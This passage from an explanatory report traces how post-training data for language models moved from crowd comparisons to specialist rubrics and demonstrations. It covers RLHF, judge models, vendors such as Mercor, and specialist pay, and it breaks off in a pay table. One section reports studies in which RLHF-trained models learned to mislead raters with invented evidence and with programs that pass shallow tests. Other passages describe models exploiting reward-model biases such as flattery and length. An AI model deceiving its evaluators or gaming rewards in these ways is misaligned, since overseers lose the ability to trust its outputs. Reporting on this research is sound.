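# From crowd comparisons to specialist rubrics and demonstrations in training AI models

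## What post-training data is and how it changed

Post-training is the stage of training that shapes how a language model answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining alone does not make a useful assistant. The model may continue a question with more questions, for example, because many web pages do. Post-training uses far less data, and much of it records people's judgments of what a good answer looks like.

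Since 2022, both the people who supply human judgments for post-training and the form of those judgments have changed. At first, developers relied mainly on crowdworkers, paid raters who mostly chose between answers and needed no professional qualification in the subject. Since about 2024, developers have turned more to paid specialists, such as physicians, lawyers and programmers, who have training or a license in the field they judge. These specialists often write down what an answer has to contain.

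### The recipe of 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, described the recipe that most later methods modify. It produced InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI to supply the human judgment. It screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, not for knowledge of medicine or law.

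Some of the contractors' work was producing demonstrations, which are finished answers or recorded pieces of work that developers train the model to imitate. Much as in pretraining, this training raises the probability that the model assigns to the words the demonstrator wrote. OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) for this step. Customers who had tried earlier versions supplied some of them, and contractors wrote others because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

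The next step relies on judging being easier than writing. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that a person who could not write a good answer can often still recognize the better of two. In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same request. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed each contractor four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which for nine answers gives 36 pairs. This step covered about 33,000 prompts.

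Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is about 0.20. If the rater picked B, it is about 1.70, and training moves the two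 scores toward each other. If raters keep picking B, its score eventually overtakes A's.

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of them, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, because a wrong answer can be preferred if the other one is worse.

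The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs receive numerical scores and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Here the model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its state after the demonstrations. The reward model only approximates the raters, and a model trained hard to score well can find answers that exploit its errors. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can repeat it by collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers.

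OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result does not depend on the tastes of the original forty contractors, though it still depends on the tastes of paid labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. They also noted that a labeler who reads a stranger's prompt may misjudge what the stranger wanted. The user's interest is even harder to capture, since what is good for a person can differ from the answer that person would pick at first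 sight.

### Checkable answers, rubrics and judge models

For some requests, a program can replace human comparisons by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of such a check as the reward. The signal is exact, but most of what people ask of a language model, such as a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a diagnosis, can't be checked this way.

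Rubrics are an attempt to extend the method to those requests. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually for one request, and an answer either meets each criterion or does not. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a request about how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. One criterion, worth nine points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. This criterion is presence-based, meaning that an answer meets it by including something rather than by avoiding a fault. A criterion can also have a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points.

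*Rubricon* (2026) reports average rubric lengths of 7.4 to 30.5 criteria across four collections written by human experts. Rubric writers often work from a reference answer, an answer accepted as good and used as a standard for scoring other answers or writing the rubric.

Paying people to check ten or thirty criteria on each of the many thousands of answers that a model produces in training would cost too much. Instead, a language model called a judge model decides whether an answer meets a criterion, or how good the answer is overall. Software then uses the criteria's weights to combine the verdicts into a single reward. This is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. It resembles RLVR, but a judge model can be wrong in ways that a unit test cannot. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

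In a small run from the same work, the researchers took 402 prompts with complex instructions and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. They set 81 prompts aside for testing and trained a small open model on the rest. The judge model cost about $12 for the run. On the test prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the answers became a third shorter. These results slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers tested the model at ten points during training and reported the best one. The average score on the training prompts had also begun to fall by the last two of five passes through the data.

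### From 2017 to 2026

RLHF is older than chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In 2017 researchers used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and in 2019 and 2020 they applied it to text, notably summaries. In March 2022, InstructGPT extended it to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for.

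In the same year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced some human raters with a language model that compared two answers using written principles, which Anthropic called a constitution. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the same course, calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data for RLHF. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats it as the start of the line of work that led to rubrics. A constitution applies to every request, while a rubric usually applies to one.

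Rubric-based training needed judge models that were good enough, and Lambert dates these to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A year later, Mu and colleagues used an intermediate form, with short written rules as direct rewards for safe behavior. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone, with no demonstration stage. According to Rezaei and colleagues, much of the field's attention then moved to reinforcement learning, and rubrics offered a way to use it where answers can't be checked automatically.

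Lambert dates the arrival of rubrics as a training method to late 2024 and 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) applied checklist rubrics to medicine and science. Rezaei and colleagues followed in October with rubrics that gain new criteria during training. The literature then grew quickly. Of the nineteen methods Shan and Shao tabulated in August 2026, seventeen date from 2025 or 2026. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), one of the works testing whether expert-curated rubrics make good rewards, reports that modest amounts of such data bring substantial gains in instruction following and in tasks where the model has to act.

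Comparisons are still in use. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for subjects without automatic checks. Researchers also use preferences to produce rubrics. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators each read pairs of long research reports in full, had to choose one from each pair, and briefly noted their main reason. The researchers used the choices to train a model that writes rubrics and kept the notes for auditing. They gave the annotators no fixed weights because they wanted to capture how people trade one quality against another on their own.

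### Who judges, and what they produce

In these years, developers changed both who provided post-training data (crowdworkers or specialists) and what those people provided (choices between answers, rubrics, or demonstrations). Either can change without the other, but short accounts usually merge the two into a single move from crowds to experts.

For InstructGPT, the same forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Demonstrations are therefore at least as old as the standard recipe, and specialists who write them today do a job that contractors did in 2022. Different groups of people can also produce the same kind of data. Rezaei and colleagues assembled two collections of rubrics under the same rules, with weighted criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. Human annotators wrote the first collection for everyday requests that users had agreed to share, with an average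 of 10.4 criteria per rubric. Experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics wrote the second for problems in their fields, with an average of 18.0.

Specialists also make pairwise comparisons. When a lawyer reads two drafts of a memo and picks one, that choice is used to train the reward model like any other. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert reports that buyers of human comparisons must book work in high-demand areas, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

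If a developer replaces crowd comparisons with rubrics from physicians and the model's medical answers improve, the gain may come from the physicians' knowledge, from the format, or both. A list of fifteen criteria carries more information than a single choice, and crowdworkers with a good guide might also have produced a useful list. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to hold either the annotators or the format fixed, for example by having the same experts both score answers against rubrics and choose between them. *JudgmentBench* notes that a lack of such paired data, from the same experts on the same tasks, had limited direct comparison of the two formats.

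Language models can also do the judging. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. He writes that model-generated data has largely replaced human-written data for demonstrations. Models write rubrics too, so a rubric in a training set may contain a specialist's judgment, a model's imitation of it, or a mixture. One prompt, which Lambert reproduces in shortened form, calls for 7 to 20 weighted items, some essential, some optional, and some describing mistakes to penalize. According to *JudgmentBench*, much work assumes that rubrics a model derives from reference answers are about as informative as experts' rubrics, but whether this holds in professional fields where experts dispute the reference answers is an open question. For the health questions in the HealthBench test, *Rubricon* reports that experts' rubrics average 14.7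 criteria, while the averages for six automatic methods range from 7.9 to 24.1.

### What developers disclose

The public can't tell how far the shift has gone, because developers rarely publish what share of their post-training data consists of comparisons, rubrics or demonstrations, or who produced each. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. By his account, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and model-generated preferences in the latest models. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private too. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. One reason for the secrecy is that data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers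 to release the data. Another is that the leading companies regard human preference data as an advantage over their rivals.

The shift from crowd comparisons to specialist work is inferred from research papers and from what companies buy and whom they hire, all of which are imperfect evidence. Papers on rubric training tend to use small open models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one that Rezaei and colleagues trained, so they don't show how much the same methods matter in commercial systems. Some also come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Most of the Rezaei team worked at Scale AI, which helped supply OpenAI's contractors in 2022. Purchases and job advertisements show that there is demand for specialists, but not what fraction of the data they produce or how much of it is used in finished models. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on human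 data that they never use in one.

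## Why developers turned from crowds to specialists

Because developers disclose so little about their human data, most of the evidence about their reasons comes from research on where crowd comparisons go wrong. Researchers knew many of the weaknesses early. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sorted them into problems with the human feedback, the reward model, and the policy (the model being trained). Some reasons for the shift favor hiring people with more knowledge, while others favor rubrics over comparisons and would have applied even if crowdworkers had been perfect judges.

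### Wrong answers that look right

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred. Raters who can check the answers mostly prefer correct ones, but raters who can't, for example because the question is about how two drugs interact, have to rely on other signs, such as a confident tone or a precise-looking statistic. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns approval, so a model's score can rise because its wrong answers become more convincing, as well as because it gives fewer of them.

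In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained two small open models on rewards that imitated human approval. One model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. A reward model scored its answers. In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and in another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other model wrote programs. Each problem came with about 34 tests on average, but the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest, because raters in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

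People then judged answers from before and after this training. For the passages, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct judgments. In all three versions, training raised the raters' approval, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

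| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The students made more errors even though they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first one. On the passages, the model had learned to invent more believable evidence.

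The size of these effects is now in doubt. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found that it cut off each passage after a few hundred words. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither it nor the model being trained could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only reward arguments for sounding good.

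Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the passages cut, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human judging. They still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment measured it.

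The experiment by Wen and colleagues offers only limited support for using specialists. Its raters were competent but short of time, and the researchers note that they did not compare raters of different ability. The results therefore reflect the raters' limited time at least as much as their knowledge. Wen and colleagues regarded the judgment of experts without a time limit as the proper standard of correctness, but thought it too expensive for large-scale training.

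Better evidence comes from OpenAI. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used the same pool of contractors that helped train ChatGPT. Some contractors planted subtle bugs in code that a model had written, and others reviewed it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and look things up. They still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than a language model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. After reading the human reviews, the researchers attributed most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were hard to find.

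The same critic model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks unrelated to code. OpenAI therefore knew by 2024 that experienced contractors were missing errors in its training data, partly because they lacked knowledge. Its researchers proposed having contractors work with the critic model rather than hiring specialists. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues also expected models to become good enough that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess their answers reliably, in which case hiring specialists would only postpone the problem.

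Unlike the work above, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares raters with different amounts of knowledge, using long answers to research questions. All the annotators were experts, but some specialized in the subject of the question (deep experts) and others in a neighboring area (near-experts). When their own answer differed from the model's, the near-experts deferred to the model significantly more often, while the deep experts tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion. A model's answer thus seems to sway people more when they know less about the subject, even if they are fairly well educated. A language-model judge also agreed more closely with the near-experts than with the deep experts, which is a reason for caution about using such judges to apply specialists' rubrics.

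### Reward models and surface features

Even when raters choose well, the reward model learns only which answer won and has to infer why. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer or to contain more bullet points, the reward model learns to score those features highly, and the model trained on its scores learns to produce them.

To measure this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For jargon, a language model might rewrite a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure to include the term "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can change other things, the researchers had the model undo the change in a second rewrite and compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, they used 100 requests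 and took the majority view of three people on each pair. They then ran the pairs through four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs across the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They gave the higher score to the longer answer 60.1% of the time and to the answer with lists 89.5% of the time. People liked lists nearly as much, so disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%. The average correlation between a feature's presence and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a reward model and -0.12 for people, who if anything leaned slightly against these features.

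The researchers looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, it was the preferred answer in 65.5% of cases. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The slight preference for jargon in the data had become a strong bias in the reward models. All four models were trained on the same public dataset, so companies' private reward models may behave differently.

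These results are often useful as an argument against comparisons, but they give little reason to avoid crowds. For four of the five features, the participants were crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, who earned a dollar for a task of three to four minutes. They resisted the surface features better than the reward models did. Physicians choosing between the same pairs would also have produced only a record of which option won.

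Replacing the reward model with a judge model doesn't solve the problem either. The three commercial judges picked the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, while people did so about half the time. A rubric may help by giving the judge a narrower question. Flattery is less likely to sway a judge checking whether an answer mentions that limewater turns milky than one choosing the better of two answers. A cheaper remedy is to keep comparisons but add training pairs in which an artificially padded or flattering answer loses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% without any loss on a standard test of reward models.

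### Specialists who still made comparisons

A developer can hire better-qualified raters and keep the same format, which is roughly what the chipmaker NVIDIA did in a series of open datasets. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers independently. Their raw judgments agreed only moderately, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers raised the figure to 0.878 by filtering out disagreement. They kept the three most similar judgments per pair and dropped the pairs on which people still disagreed or had no clear preference.

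For the next dataset, NVIDIA matched annotators to subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. For 4,918 comparisons on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject. For 8,857 comparisons on code, they needed work experience in software engineering. Another 8,063 required fluency in one of thirteen languages other than English, and the remaining 18,638 covered general requests. The annotators still did the task crowdworkers had done for years, saying which of two answers was better and by how much, and explaining why in a sentence or two.

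Developers turned to specialists, the researchers say, because people bring harder tasks to models as the models improve, and judging the results takes expertise. They add that language models had taken over part of the crowd's work. In 2023 two open datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. GPT-4 was better than poorly supervised crowdworkers but tended to favor its own answers. When a model can do a crowdworker's job for less than a cent, developers have little reason to pay for anything except judgments that models can't yet make. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models, so they evidently expected specialist data to be worth the cost.

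It is hard to tell how much the matching helped. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on the general, STEM and code comparisons together scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The same starting model scored 68.6% when trained on the previous dataset. But a model trained only on the 4,918 STEM comparisons did about as well as one trained only on the 18,638 general ones, scoring 68.9% against 69.7% on JudgeBench and 78.4% against 77.1% on RM-Bench, a similar test. Each specialist comparison may be more useful, or the gains may level off after a few thousand examples. The subsets also contained different requests, so the effect of the annotators can't be isolated.

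Specialist comparisons did not always help. Training on the code subset alone gave 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, lower than the 59.5% from general comparisons alone. The researchers suspect their instructions were the cause. They had asked the software engineers to judge comments and style as well as correctness, as a colleague would in a code review, but the test measures only whether a program works.

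Better-qualified raters also did not remove the bias toward length. The English-language reward model chose a short correct answer over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. A reward model that NVIDIA trained only on the comparisons in other languages fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Annotators matched to their field supplied about two fifths of the English comparisons, so this isn't a clean test of specialists, but it suggests that removing the bias takes more than changing the raters.

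### Something to check outside mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gave developers a reward that models could not raise by making their answers more appealing, but the method depends on a program being able to check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this dependence as fundamental. After the method succeeded in mathematics and programming, researchers looked for something similar for medicine, law and ordinary advice.

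Rubrics were a natural candidate because they required only a small change to the existing training procedure. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats a checkable answer as a rubric with a single criterion, so developers can keep the procedure and add criteria. For a question about chest pain, a physician might require that the answer ask how long the pain has lasted, name the symptoms that call for an ambulance, and avoid a firm diagnosis.

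The evidence for this motive is good, since researchers state it themselves when they introduce rubric training. But it's a motive for using rubrics, which don't always require specialists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a method called QuRL that draws the criteria for each question from web pages. It also describes rubrics in mathematics itself, where they penalize faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and a study in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone. Specialists are needed where the web is an unreliable guide to what a good answer needs, or where practitioners have never written it down.

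A checkable reward can also teach a model the wrong behavior if the check covers too little. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the model's programs improved, and its incorrect programs misled raters far less often.

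### One rubric for every new answer

Specialists' time is expensive, and a physician who compares two answers to a question about chest pain produces a judgment of only those two. If the physician spends the same time writing criteria for the question, a judge model can apply them to any answer to it, including answers that a better model writes months later. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls rubrics reusable reward functions for this reason.

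The medical training set in that work had about 20,000 prompts, and the model wrote 16 answers each time it came to a prompt, so a single pass through the data would produce about 320,000 answers. Comparing every pair of answers to one prompt would take 120 comparisons. A single rubric for that prompt can be reused to grade all 16.

Developers reuse comparisons too, since the reward model applies what it learned from them to new requests and answers. But its scores become less reliable as the model in training produces answers less like the ones people compared. A rubric is written for one request, and its criteria apply to any answer to that request, so the limewater criterion is as valid for the thousandth answer as for the first. However, each new request needs a new rubric, whereas a reward model can score answers to requests that nobody anticipated. This pushes developers toward having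 language models write most rubrics.

Reusing a rubric is affordable when the judge model is cheap to run. The Scale AI researchers gave judge models of different sizes pairs of health answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version. A rubric made every judge better at picking the approved answer, and the smallest judges improved the most. This supports the economic argument for rubrics, but it doesn't show that cost was why developers switched. No developer has published a calculation that led it from comparisons to rubrics. The training results in *Rubrics as Rewards* don't settle the matter either, because its main medical test compared rubrics with overall scores from a judge model and imitation of expert answers, but not with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

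### Selling to professionals

A company that wants to sell models to hospitals, law firms and software departments needs answers that the professionals there will accept. A specialist's approval is much better evidence that they will than a crowdworker's. This would also help explain why the specialists are so often physicians, lawyers and programmers.

There is little public evidence that developers turned to specialists to win business customers. McAleese and colleagues worked on code partly because they considered it one of the most important and economically impactful uses of an assistant. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, grades models by rubrics that physicians wrote, so at least one developer measures its products against a professional standard. Scale AI, in its account of *Rubrics as Rewards*, presents the cheaper judges as a major benefit for business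 customers. These examples suggest where developers and vendors expect to make money, but none shows a developer replacing crowdworkers for that reason. This motive, unlike the others, also involves the buyer, and a hospital or firm that pays for a model may have a different idea of a good answer from the patient or client who reads it.

### The vendors' interest

A less flattering explanation is that data vendors promoted the change because they earn more from specialists' work than from crowdworkers'. Vendors do have close ties to the research. *Rubrics as Rewards* was written at Scale AI, which also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference and for every English-language part of HelpSteer3-Preference. Another vendor, Snorkel AI, supplied 40 of the 51 lawyers whose judgments make up *JudgmentBench*. Scale AI describes the human role in its method as rising from "simple preference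 labeler" to "expert architect", wording that suits a company selling the more expensive service.

Yet an experiment by Scale AI, which itself sells physicians' time, gives buyers a reason to hesitate. The researchers trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% when the reward came from physicians' rubrics and 35.9% when it came from rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. The test used physicians' rubrics, which should if anything have favored the model trained on them. When the language model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. Experts might therefore need to write only a good reference answer instead of a full rubric, and Scale AI acknowledges that a stronger language model can write that too.

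Developers also had evidence of their own. OpenAI used its own critic model to find errors in training data that its experienced contractors had rated flawless. NVIDIA, which argues for specialist annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, makes its money from chips, not annotation. Some developers hire specialists directly, without vendors, and vendors were already selling comparisons, so they would have had a business either way. The vendors' commercial interest probably explains some of the enthusiasm for expert rubrics in published research, and perhaps some of the speed of the change, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's contractors missed those errors.

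## How specialists are hired, paid and instructed

A developer can employ physicians or lawyers directly, but it often buys their work from vendors that recruit specialists, assign them tasks and deliver the results. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Journalists have taken particular interest in Mercor, which started in San Francisco in 2023 as a recruiting platform. Its projects are confidential, so public knowledge of how a commission works is pieced together from people who worked on different projects.

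### What a developer orders

Mercor's products include rubrics, demonstrations, comparisons for RLHF and tests of finished models, according to Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors. Mercor also builds reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks such as closing a month's accounts in a copy of an accounting program. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained why AI laboratories need rubrics more than raw text in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025.

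According to Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Foody ranks software engineers as the specialists in most demand, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Mercor also recruits journalists, mechanics, comedians and wine experts.

In the company post *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) distinguishes knowledge of how a task is done from knowledge of how a particular company does it, with its own policies and quality standards. A bank that orders a test of its AI system wants both, so an accountant who writes criteria for the bank is partly recording its preferences, which may differ from what its customers need.

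### How Mercor recruits

Mercor already had a large collection of résumés when it moved into training data. Applicants now go through an application, an interview with an AI system and a staff review, according to Fortune (2026). The interview is a structured video call of about twenty minutes. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. If each had one interview, the calls would have taken about 156,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work for one person.

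Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which excerpts a March 2026 magazine report, describes the experience of one applicant, Katya (a pseudonym), who believed she had lost her job because of ChatGPT. A disembodied male voice named Melvin interviewed her, asking specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work on the condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

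An interview like this probably reveals more about a person's career than about their skill at writing criteria, which few professions teach. It also selects for people with time to do the work. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of press coverage, reports that some of Mercor's contractors used to work at Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, and that others do the work alongside their regular jobs. The word "specialist" thus covers practicing physicians, retired bankers and laid-off lawyers. In 2025 Mercor had about 30,000 contractors, and Fortune reports that 80% of them were in the United States.

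### What the specialist writes

Katya joined a project on Slack where hundreds of people were already working. Each wrote a request that someone might make to a chatbot, then the ideal answer, and then a detailed checklist of criteria that defined that answer. The order matters because a different answer that is just as good may earn no credit under a checklist that describes one person's ideal answer.

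Alice Chiao, the emergency physician in the CNN report, has about twenty years of experience and used to teach at Stanford University's medical school. She bases her requests on cases she has seen in primary and emergency care, and writes them as either a patient or a physician would. A patient might ask whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor, while a physician might enter the terse jargon of an intake form. The model sometimes gives answers that Chiao would not have thought of. When she finds something misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a replacement, which she told Gold had to be "safe, accurate, and applicable to the user at hand".

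Many projects also require requests that the current model answers wrongly. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Mercor's specialists write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. Developers want hard requests because reinforcement learning needs some answers to score higher than others. If the model writes sixteen answers and all of them meet every criterion, they earn the same reward, and there is no better answer to favor. The same is true if all sixteen score zero. The most useful requests are those the model answers well on some attempts and badly on others.

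A physician could write a request based on Chiao's example of the feverish child. If the parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4°C, a current model will very likely recommend immediate medical care, because fever in a baby under three months can be a sign of serious infection. To make the request harder, the physician might leave out the age and have the parent, writing in the second week of October, mention in the middle of a complaint about sleepless nights that the baby was born at the end of August. A model that misses the date may give advice suited to a toddler, such as fluids, rest and a call to the doctor if the fever lasts. The rubric could give ten points for telling the parent to seek care immediately and three for explaining that the baby's age is the reason, and take away eight for advice to wait.

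Real parents write like this, so the harder request may also be more realistic. But requests chosen because a model failed on them don't represent what people usually ask. They include more traps and rare conditions than ordinary requests do, and few of the plain questions that a model might answer correctly but in a wordy or condescending way.

The requirement also gets harder to meet as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that when he enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, it gives the answer within half an hour.

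The method is harder to apply in subjects where specialists disagree about what is good. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humor magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that the project ran into differences of taste and would have needed people who knew what is funny in different places. Physicians disagree less often about whether a feverish newborn needs care, but they may also differ over how much to reassure a worried parent.

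### How vendors check the work

At Mercor, specialists consult other experts in their field before settling on a rubric, which they then use to grade the model's answers. This lets colleagues object to a criterion before it affects any score, but it can't remove an assumption that the whole group shares.

A vendor or its client can check comparisons by measuring how often people agree, as NVIDIA did with Scale AI's annotators. Rubrics are harder to check this way because two good physicians may write different criteria for the same question.

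Vendors monitor workers as well as checking their work. Lawsuits against Mercor describe screenshots of contractors' computers, and the plaintiffs accuse the company of sharing its monitoring data with clients. One worker wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a vendor had falsely accused them of cheating, closed their account and left $3,000 of work unpaid. Dagens PS repeats this account and describes complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that lead to no work.

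### What stays confidential

Mercor did not tell Katya whose model she was training. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* describes this secrecy as general practice at the company. It keeps the developer's plans from competitors, but the specialist has to guess who will read the answers. A lawyer who knew that a model was meant for tenants without legal training could write criteria about plain language and deadlines. Without that knowledge, the lawyer may write criteria based on what a senior colleague would expect. OpenAI's labelers in 2022 already had to guess what a stranger wanted, which is harder when the product is hidden.

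Developers have said more about the people behind the data they publish, such as HealthBench's physicians and HelpSteer3's annotators, than about those behind the data they keep private. A ChatGPT user cannot learn from what was disclosed about either dataset who wrote the criteria that shaped an answer.

Specialists can disclose their employers' confidential information in the tasks they write. A banker who still has a job, for example, may base a task closely on a real deal. According to Slashdot, Foody acknowledged at a conference in 2025 that the volume of work submitted to Mercor could compromise companies' trade secrets.

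### What the work pays

Rates depend heavily on the profession. Most figures in the table come from Mercor's advertisements or its compilation of pay data from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Dagens PS collected these figures in 2026. The rate for poets comes from the interview with Foody in Conversations with Tyler.

| Work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Physicians at Mercor | 110–250 |
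| Finance specialists at Mercor | 60–180 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 |
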